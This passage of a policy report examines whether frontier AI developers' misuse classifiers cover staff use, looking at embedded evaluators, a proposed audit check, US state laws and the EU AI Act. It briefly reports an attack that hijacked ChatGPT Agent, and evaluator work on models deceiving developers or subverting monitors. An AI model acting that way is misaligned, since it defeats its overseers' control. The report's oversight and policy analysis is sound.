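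OpenAI also worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that Anthropic, too, has given both institutes access to non-public versions of its classifiers.

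This testing is much better evidence of how well classifiers work than of where companies run them. OpenAI says the testing covered public products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and does not mention tests of the tools its staff use.

The method could still work on those tools. The UK institute tested a product from end to end and found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A tester who checked only the classifier would have missed them. A similar test of an internal chat tool could show whether employees' questions reach the classifier.

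### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies had signed up evaluators by December, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | Team and duration | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
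| METR | Anthropic | Six people; duration not established | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | Not established | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Not established | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and alignment |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |
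| METR | OpenAI | Not established | Misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a proposed test of its monitors |
| Transluce, a research lab | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire, a research lab | OpenAI | Not established | What happens inside models during training |

None of these subjects is misuse by staff, though two of the arrangements at Anthropic come close to covering it. METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They have no access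 to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction publicly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

SecureBio's review deals more directly with weapons, but SecureBio has less access. It is examining a chapter of a report, and under Anthropic's first tier of access it needs the company's approval to publish. It might ask which internal tools lack biology filters, but a written answer could repeat the kind of mistake Anthropic made about its contractor platforms.

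Faculty's independence is open to question because its parent, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the lab they assess.

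OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and wrote that the first assessments would focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". The work concerns how models behave, not whether OpenAI's release safeguards cover its staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, includes whether models attempt subversion during internal deployment among its subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating by models.

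OpenAI's terms would also make it hard to publish what an employee says about missing filters. Apollo cannot report information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the internal chat tool has no biology classifier. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not report the missing classifier without its own evidence.

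Assessors may not hear from employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if such an employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

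Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

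Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can examine and sets different conditions for each. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is more favourable. It describes the four organisations as credible and their investigations as valuable, but agrees that the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Both are right that the terms fall short of the promise. But to check something as narrow as whether a classifier is running, an assessor needs access to the right tool more than to the whole company.

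### The auditor clause in the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of controls and audits. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team then makes sure these controls work. Each company also agrees to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

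The companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December. According to the White House, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Most of this was still to come in early December, although OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its compliance.

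The accord could lead to a check on staff use, because an auditor examining biosecurity controls "during training and deployment" might reasonably ask whether they cover employees. But the published descriptions of the accord do not mention employees' requests. In December, the White House's description of the controls emphasised models that reach computer systems "in unexpected ways". The accord's audit also depends on the companies' willingness to continue, unlike an audit required by statute.

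### What companies could disclose without an inspection

An outside inspection is expensive, and a company could start by publishing more itself. Jacob Charnock and three colleagues propose a list of disclosures about internally used models in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The items most relevant to staff are:

- which safety mitigations the company uses, such as output monitoring, logging and classifiers, and how it has stress-tested them
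- which uses of the models it prohibits
- what rules apply to employees, such as an acceptable use policy, and how staff can report incidents
- who has access, including the approximate number of employees, their seniority and any tiers of access

The first item would prompt a company to name its classifiers, though it could do so without specifying which internal tools they run on. The examples in the item on prohibited uses all concern what a model might do on its own or without supervision, such as changing its own weights or putting code into production. A company could therefore answer that item fully without revealing whether an employee may ask about nerve agents. The acceptable use policy is a better place to look for that.

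Charnock and colleagues select four priorities for companies that find the whole list too burdensome. The four include the mitigations but not the prohibited uses or the number of people with access. A company that followed only the short list might say that it has a biology classifier without saying how many people work without it.

Companies have several reasons to resist outside checks. Describing a particular monitor or classifier may help someone evade it. Details of how staff use models could reveal trade secrets, such as where in the training process a company relies on AI. A company may also fear that revealing weak controls would hurt its reputation, and that fear could discourage it from examining its own practices closely.

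Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a high-level summary, redacted where necessary, and give fuller reports privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest an update every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Dividing the information between public and private reports largely meets the first two objections. The public summary could state that classifiers cover the staff chat tool and that 60 people are exempt, and the private report could contain the settings and the list of tools.

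It doesn't fully meet the third, because a regulator who reads the private report may still find the controls inadequate. The proposal's reply is that companies benefit from finding weaknesses early. That is true of a company that wants to fix them, but only if it looks for them.

The proposal also acknowledges that it leaves the problem of verification unsolved. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record would count against them if the truth came out later. This is a fair point about deliberate falsehoods, but Anthropic's February report shows that a company can also publish an incomplete account by mistake.

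### The smallest check that would settle a coverage statement

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research argued for assessments designed to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo was concerned with models that scheme against their developers. Its related post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), gives the example of checking whether a company's monitors cover all deployments. A statement that misuse classifiers cover employees' queries is the same kind of claim, and a checker could settle it with a sample of access records and some test queries from ordinary staff accounts.

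The company would first state in writing which classifiers run, on which tools and model variants, and which people are exempt. The checker would then draw a random sample of staff sessions from the system that records who used which model, and look for a matching record that the classifier ran for each one. The sample must not come from the classifier's own logs, because a session that bypassed the classifier would not appear there. The checker would need the time, tool, model variant and account type for each session, but not the text of the conversation.

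The sample can be fairly small. If the classifier were missing from 1% of sessions, a checker who examined 300 sessions would have less than a 5% chance of finding that it ran on every one. People can read 300 records themselves. By contrast, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

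A random sample can miss a tool that few people use. If a tool accounts for 0.5% of sessions, a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of including none of them, and most of the dangerous queries may come from a research tool of that kind. The checker should therefore sample sessions from every tool on the company's list, and compare the list with the access records to find any missing tools.

For the test queries, the checker would choose a question that the classifier reliably blocks on the public product. An ordinary employee, such as a product engineer, and a contractor would each send it through every internal tool. The checker would pick the accounts and the day without warning the team that runs the classifiers. The test would pass only if the checker found the classifier's own record of the query, since the model may refuse because of its training even when no classifier is running.

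The records and the queries make up for each other's weaknesses. A company could switch on its classifiers just for the day of the test, but accurate records from earlier months would reveal this, and the queries test whether the records are accurate. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the missing flags could have been mistaken for a lack of dangerous questions, but a single test query from a contractor's account could have revealed the problem at any time during the eleven-month gap.

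Passing the check would show that the classifiers ran on the listed tools during the period examined. The company would need to repeat it for each new model or tool. The check would not measure how well the classifiers recognise disguised questions, which the government institutes test. It also would not add protection when a researcher loads a model directly, though the access records should show how often that happens.

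This check would also work better at some companies than at others. Z.ai has told the Future of Life Institute that it requires protections against misuse when staff use a model broadly, and the check could test that claim. Google makes no such claim, so a checker would have to examine its background checks and access restrictions instead.

At Anthropic, METR's team already has company hardware and much of the necessary access. Its own accounts would be a poor choice for the test queries because they resemble those of Anthropic's risk assessors, who may have exemptions that ordinary engineers lack. METR would need Anthropic's permission to use a few ordinary accounts instead.

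## What American state laws require developers to disclose about internal use

No American state requires a developer to tell the public whether its misuse classifiers cover its own staff. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that require the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments. As of early December 2026, only California's rules on internal use had taken effect. A developer can comply with all three laws without revealing that some employees work without the classifiers, as long as it has not promised otherwise.

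### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting operations used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the law). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta exceed the revenue threshold, but it is unclear whether Z.ai does.

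Under section 22757.12, each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on catastrophic risk. It has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, and four of them bear on staff use:

- the mitigations it applies to models that could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it reviews those mitigations when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
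- how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties"
- how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", a category "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms"

California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these disclosures. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. A company could therefore describe background checks and access limits as its whole approach to internal use. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so companies decide for themselves when internal use is extensive enough to require a review.

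Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model they deploy. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use doesn't require a report. The definition excludes access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which probably covers the contractors who rate Claude's answers for Anthropic.

### What goes to the state in private

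California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" if they inform the office in writing. The law doesn't prescribe what a summary has to contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* criticises it for not specifying which information about internal use developers should disclose.

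The office must limit access to the summaries to people with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report on safety incidents for the legislature and the governor, but that report does not cover the summaries. The public may therefore never learn what the summaries contain, even in aggregate.

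Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group.

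Californian legislators had considered making more of this public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), which analyzed an earlier draft of the bill, listed "Internal use assessment publication" among the requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, making the internal-use assessments confidential, dropping independent audits planned from 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill.

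### Whether misuse by an employee counts

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to severe harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

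- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber attack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers an employee who gets expert help with a pathogen from an internal model, if the likely harm is large enough. The part on weapons applies no matter who asks. The definition also lists "use" separately from "deployment", which covers only access for third parties. In their findings, the legislators mentioned risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". They also used the word "including" before mentioning models that circumvent oversight, and that word normally marks an example rather than a limit.

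The framework duty refers to internal use in general. A company might argue that a rogue employee's secret project is not its own use of the model, but it would still have developed the model, stored it and given the employee access.

The definition is less clear about hacking. It would cover an attack by an agent acting alone, but an employee who directs an agent through the same attack step by step is arguably providing human oversight, which may put the attack outside the definition. Legislators appear to have written this part with autonomous models in mind.

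The threshold also excludes smaller crimes. An employee who used a model to poison one colleague would not create a catastrophic risk. A company could also conclude that insider misuse is too unlikely to be "material", but that would be a judgement about probability, not a claim that the law does not cover employees.

The rules on reporting incidents focus more on misbehaving models than on misuse by employees. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. They don't have to report an employee who got weapons advice from a model but was caught before anyone was harmed.

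The better reading is that SB 53 covers weapons misuse by staff, although its drafters were thinking mainly about models that escape control. On that reading, a framework that addresses only loss of control omits part of what the law covers. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so the same reading applies to their laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

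The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amending bill, lists the same framework subjects as California's law but requires a fuller description of them. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California only requires companies to describe how they approach it. A single sentence about "appropriate controls on internal use" would probably satisfy California more easily than New York. Neither law expressly requires a company to list its classifiers or count the people exempt from them.

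New York requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of their internal-use assessments to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. They can use a different schedule only if the office agrees, whereas California lets developers set their own reasonable schedule. The New York office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

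The summaries are meant to be confidential, but the bill contains what looks like a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. That argument would probably fail, because the bill also requires the office to set up a confidential submission system and protect the reports from unauthorised access.

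New York's office can also adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. This power could matter more than the wording of the framework duty. For example, the office might require developers to report how many employees use models without misuse classifiers, and the legislature would not need to pass another law.

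### The Illinois audits

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later.

Illinois also requires developers to send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In the version of the bill that the state Senate passed, this duty has no separate 2028 start date, so it probably begins in 2027. The summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests.

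The main addition is an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". Under the Senate's version (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The audit report must describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the requirements.

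Auditors use "internal controls" to mean the procedures that keep a company to its own rules. Auditing those procedures is different from testing whether a classifier blocks an employee's question. If a developer states in its framework that classifiers cover all staff, the auditor has a reason to check, and the law gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials. But if the developer relies on background checks instead, the auditor can confirm that the checks happen and report full compliance.

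The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. But it might notice the missing classifiers while examining how the company manages internal use, and the requirement for a detailed assessment gives it some latitude to mention them.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can also require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes. The public version of a finding about employees could therefore lack some useful details.

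### Who may act as an auditor

John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained during debate that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Later amendments clarified who qualifies. In the version the Senate passed, auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer can pay for the audit if the payment does not depend on the result.

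In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed state-recognised private bodies that could certify models, and its AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. It is unclear whether either bill became law. Neither changes who may audit a company under SB 53, which requires no audit. Illinois applies its own test of an auditor's competence and independence. A Californian register could help a developer find an auditor, but registration alone would not meet that test.

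### A developer with 100 unfiltered researchers

The hypothetical developer described earlier runs misuse classifiers on 1,900 of its 2,000 staff but not on the other 100, who are researchers. Suppose it qualifies as a large developer in all three states, and its framework describes its approach to internal use as "access controls, staff vetting and monitoring", all of which it does.

| State | What it must publish | What it must tell the state in private | What it may leave unsaid |
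|---|---|---|---|
| California, now | Its general approach to mitigations and internal-use risk | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | That classifiers do not cover the 100 researchers |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same subjects "in detail" | A similar summary, on a schedule the state accepts | The number of researchers, and probably the missing classifiers |
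| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | From 2028, its framework and a redacted audit report | A similar summary, probably from 2027 | The missing classifiers, unless the auditor reports them |

What the states learn in private depends on what the company assessed. If it assessed the risk from the 100 researchers and decided that vetting and logs made that risk low, a fair summary should mention their exemption. But a summary that reads "we assessed insider misuse and found the risk low" might also comply, because none of the laws specifies how detailed a summary must be. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment.

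If the company assessed only whether its agents might escape oversight, it would have nothing to summarise about the researchers. But its framework is supposed to cover all catastrophic risk from internal use, so a regulator who reads the definition broadly could ask why the company never considered weapons misuse by staff.

The answer changes if the framework contains a coverage statement such as "Misuse classifiers run on all internal use of our frontier models." Leaving the 100 researchers without classifiers would then breach the company's own framework, and that carries a penalty even if nobody is hurt. In Illinois, the auditor would have to describe the breach if it was material. A developer that promises more therefore takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, even if both leave the same number of people without classifiers. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks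 general.

### The published frameworks

SB 53 gives bypassing oversight mechanisms as one example of internal-use risk, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only where the risk comes from such bypassing. If weapons misuse by an employee counts as a catastrophic risk, the framework's assessment of that risk has a gap. OpenAI could answer that its staff screening, access controls and rate limits already manage the danger, and that the *Preparedness Framework* covers the rest. The gap is therefore a weakness in the document but does not prove a violation.

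The public summary of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework does not distinguish employees from customers, so readers cannot tell from it whether Anthropic has described how it manages misuse by staff.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses the issue most directly, in its paragraph on insider misuse. If Google relies on this document to comply with SB 53, that paragraph probably meets the duty to describe its approach, since the law does not require classifiers. Google's refusal to extend its misuse safeguards to staff may therefore fit the disclosure law more easily than OpenAI's narrower account of internal use.

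Meta's promise to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the authorities closely follows the legal duty to report privately. It is unclear whether xAI's framework addresses misuse by staff.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written partly to meet SB 53, describes an imaginary developer that runs lighter tests before it gives a model to new teams, adds new tools or uses the model for significant internal operations. These triggers are more specific than "extensive" use. The sample also limits unmonitored access to weights and includes a section on internal-use risk reports. Yet for a model that could carry out damaging cyber attacks, it requires identity checks on users "before externally deploying" the model, so even a framework written with internal use in mind can leave staff out of those checks. METR does not present the sample as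 a recommendation or claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

### Proposals for fuller duties

If the states adopted the disclosure list that Charnock and colleagues propose, a quarterly summary would have to describe the safeguards on internal models and who has access to those models. To answer the question about the 100 researchers, it would also have to include how many people work without each safeguard.

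Anthropic recommends that developers enforce an internal usage policy against every employee, including the chief executive, but none of the three state laws includes this. A legislature could adopt the recommendation, but enforcement would depend on logs and on someone reading them.

In 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of a stronger national law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish risk frameworks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Roll Call reported that the frameworks would cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and that outside organisations licensed through CAISI would check compliance twice a year. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. At that rate, a breach as long as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's contractor filters could in theory cost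 more than $300 million.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obligations under that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), depend on how much a company and its affiliates have spent on AI development over 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

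The bill separates two tasks that the Illinois audit only partly covers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's supportive commentary, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, auditors would certify that large developers follow their own frameworks, while licensed verification organisations would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. A verifier could therefore decide that exempting 100 researchers from filters is unsafe even if the company's framework permits it. It might also accept vetting and logs as sufficient, since the bill doesn't set detailed technical standards in law.

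The bill's incident rules still focus on models and stolen weights. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary, lists three kinds of incident that would count even if no harm resulted: unauthorised access to weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control. None of these would cover an employee who obtained weapons advice from a model they had permission to use.

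### Whether federal law could override the states

President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though it can direct federal officials to challenge one in court. Congress does not appear to have passed either House proposal by early December 2026, so the three state laws still stand.

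SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress overrode the states' rules on internal use without replacing them, California officials would no longer receive the quarterly summaries. What the public can read would change little, because those summaries are already secret.

Under the version of the Illinois Act that the state Senate passed, a developer can comply by following designated federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as rules on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits. The conditions for designating them do not mention internal-use summaries, so Illinois might accept federal rules that never require a developer to report on internal use.

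## What European Union law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers a model that only its developer's employees use. It much more clearly covers a model that the developer also offers to customers in Europe, including the versions its staff use. The developer must then manage the model's most serious risks during internal use too, but it does not have to run misuse classifiers on employees' requests. Most of what the developer reports about internal use goes to the regulator, not the public.

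### Models that customers in Europe can use

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, and for the general-purpose AI models inside them. The strictest model rules apply to models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber attacks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these systemic risks.

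These duties depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Offering it through an app or an API clearly qualifies, even for free.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, as the same model. An early checkpoint, a helpful-only copy and the public product would therefore all be one model, and the provider has to manage its systemic risks continuously. The provider can't avoid its duties by arguing that it released only the filtered version. The Commission accepts safeguards as a way to meet those duties, but not as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class.

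Misuse by one employee is less clearly a systemic risk. The Act's definition requires a risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which fits poorly with one person getting weapons advice. But the definition also covers foreseeable harm to public health and safety, and the Commission includes risks that arise from a model's use. A company that ignored insider misuse in its assessment could argue that the Act allows this, but the argument would not be a strong one.

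### Models that never leave the company

Anthropic reportedly has no plans to release its internal Model 2. If Model 2 came from the same pre-training run as a released Claude model, the two would count as one model under the guidelines. If it had its own run, its legal position would be harder to determine.

Under the text of Article 2, a developer has a good argument that the Act does not apply to a model that no outsider has received. The article covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, however, the article mentions only placing on the market, and in ordinary language a model kept inside the company isn't on a market. The Act's definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they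 reach the market.

Pistillo (2025), who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argues the opposite in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. His main argument is that employees rarely use a bare model. They use a chat tool or a coding agent built around it, which is an AI system, and a company that gives this tool to its staff in the EU puts that system into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a provider that builds its own model into such a system should be considered to have placed the model on the market.

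Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that "placing on the market" covers any use in the provider's own business. He finds it less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. But he points out that excluding internal general-purpose models could have the strange result that the Act covers weaker models inside a company but not the strongest.

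Recital 97 also exempts "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model with systemic risk cannot qualify for this exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give internal use that is essential to a product or service as an example of placing a model on the market. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot might meet that test, while one that summarises staff meetings probably would not.

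These are the Commission's views, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that follows the narrower reading risks having to defend it in court.

Whether the Act applies also depends on location. An internal tool open only to staff in California may fall outside the Act, but opening it to an office in Dublin would make it harder to argue that nobody uses it in the EU. Pistillo adds that the Act might apply even if only the system's output, such as research results, reaches European staff. He considers it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

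### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes the exclusion a poor fit for a general-purpose model that both researchers and the marketing team use. A recital distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act can cover.

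Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation and judges whether work counts as science by its scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to misbehave under laboratory conditions would probably qualify, but work on making better use of the company's chips would not. He acknowledges that neither test is reliable, because some pure science is very large, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the results of basic research can end up in the next product.

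Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo interprets this exemption as ending when the company deploys the model to its own staff, not when the model reaches customers. Even for a model that the company later releases, the exemption is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that providers must manage risks from the start of pre-training.

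### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

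Under that chapter, each signatory writes a safety and security framework describing how it keeps systemic risks acceptable. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged those risks acceptable. The glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", so the judgement must cover the signatory's own use. The Code therefore covers staff use more clearly than the Act does, though the signatory still chooses the safeguards.

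OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code. The summary's coverage of internal use is limited and narrower than the Code's definition of use, but OpenAI's full framework may cover more.

Signatories also write a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report should describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* objects that the Code does not specify what information about internal deployments companies should disclose.

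Another item in the same measure is more useful for judging a coverage statement. It requires signatories to describe the model versions they sell "and/or" use, including how their safeguards against systemic risk differ. A company whose staff use a helpful-only version should therefore report that version and its missing refusals. The duty is less clear if the company has only switched off a classifier, because it could argue that the model version is unchanged.

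The report must also describe how the company intends the model to behave, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains. Measure 7.3 calls for a description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. These descriptions could reveal a good deal about automated research but little about what employees may ask the model.

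The Code's security measures cover insiders, for example through background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, but they are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised access, not misuse by authorised staff. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. These evaluators assess the model and need not check which filters run on staff accounts.

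| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | The framework | A summary where needed to manage the risks |
| Model Report | The report | A summary where needed to manage the risks |
| Technical documentation | Only what it requests | Nothing required |
| Serious incident reports | The reports | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | The published summary | The same summary |

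The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, therefore has to know what to ask for. The *Model Documentation Form* in the transparency chapter requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose.

### Which developers signed

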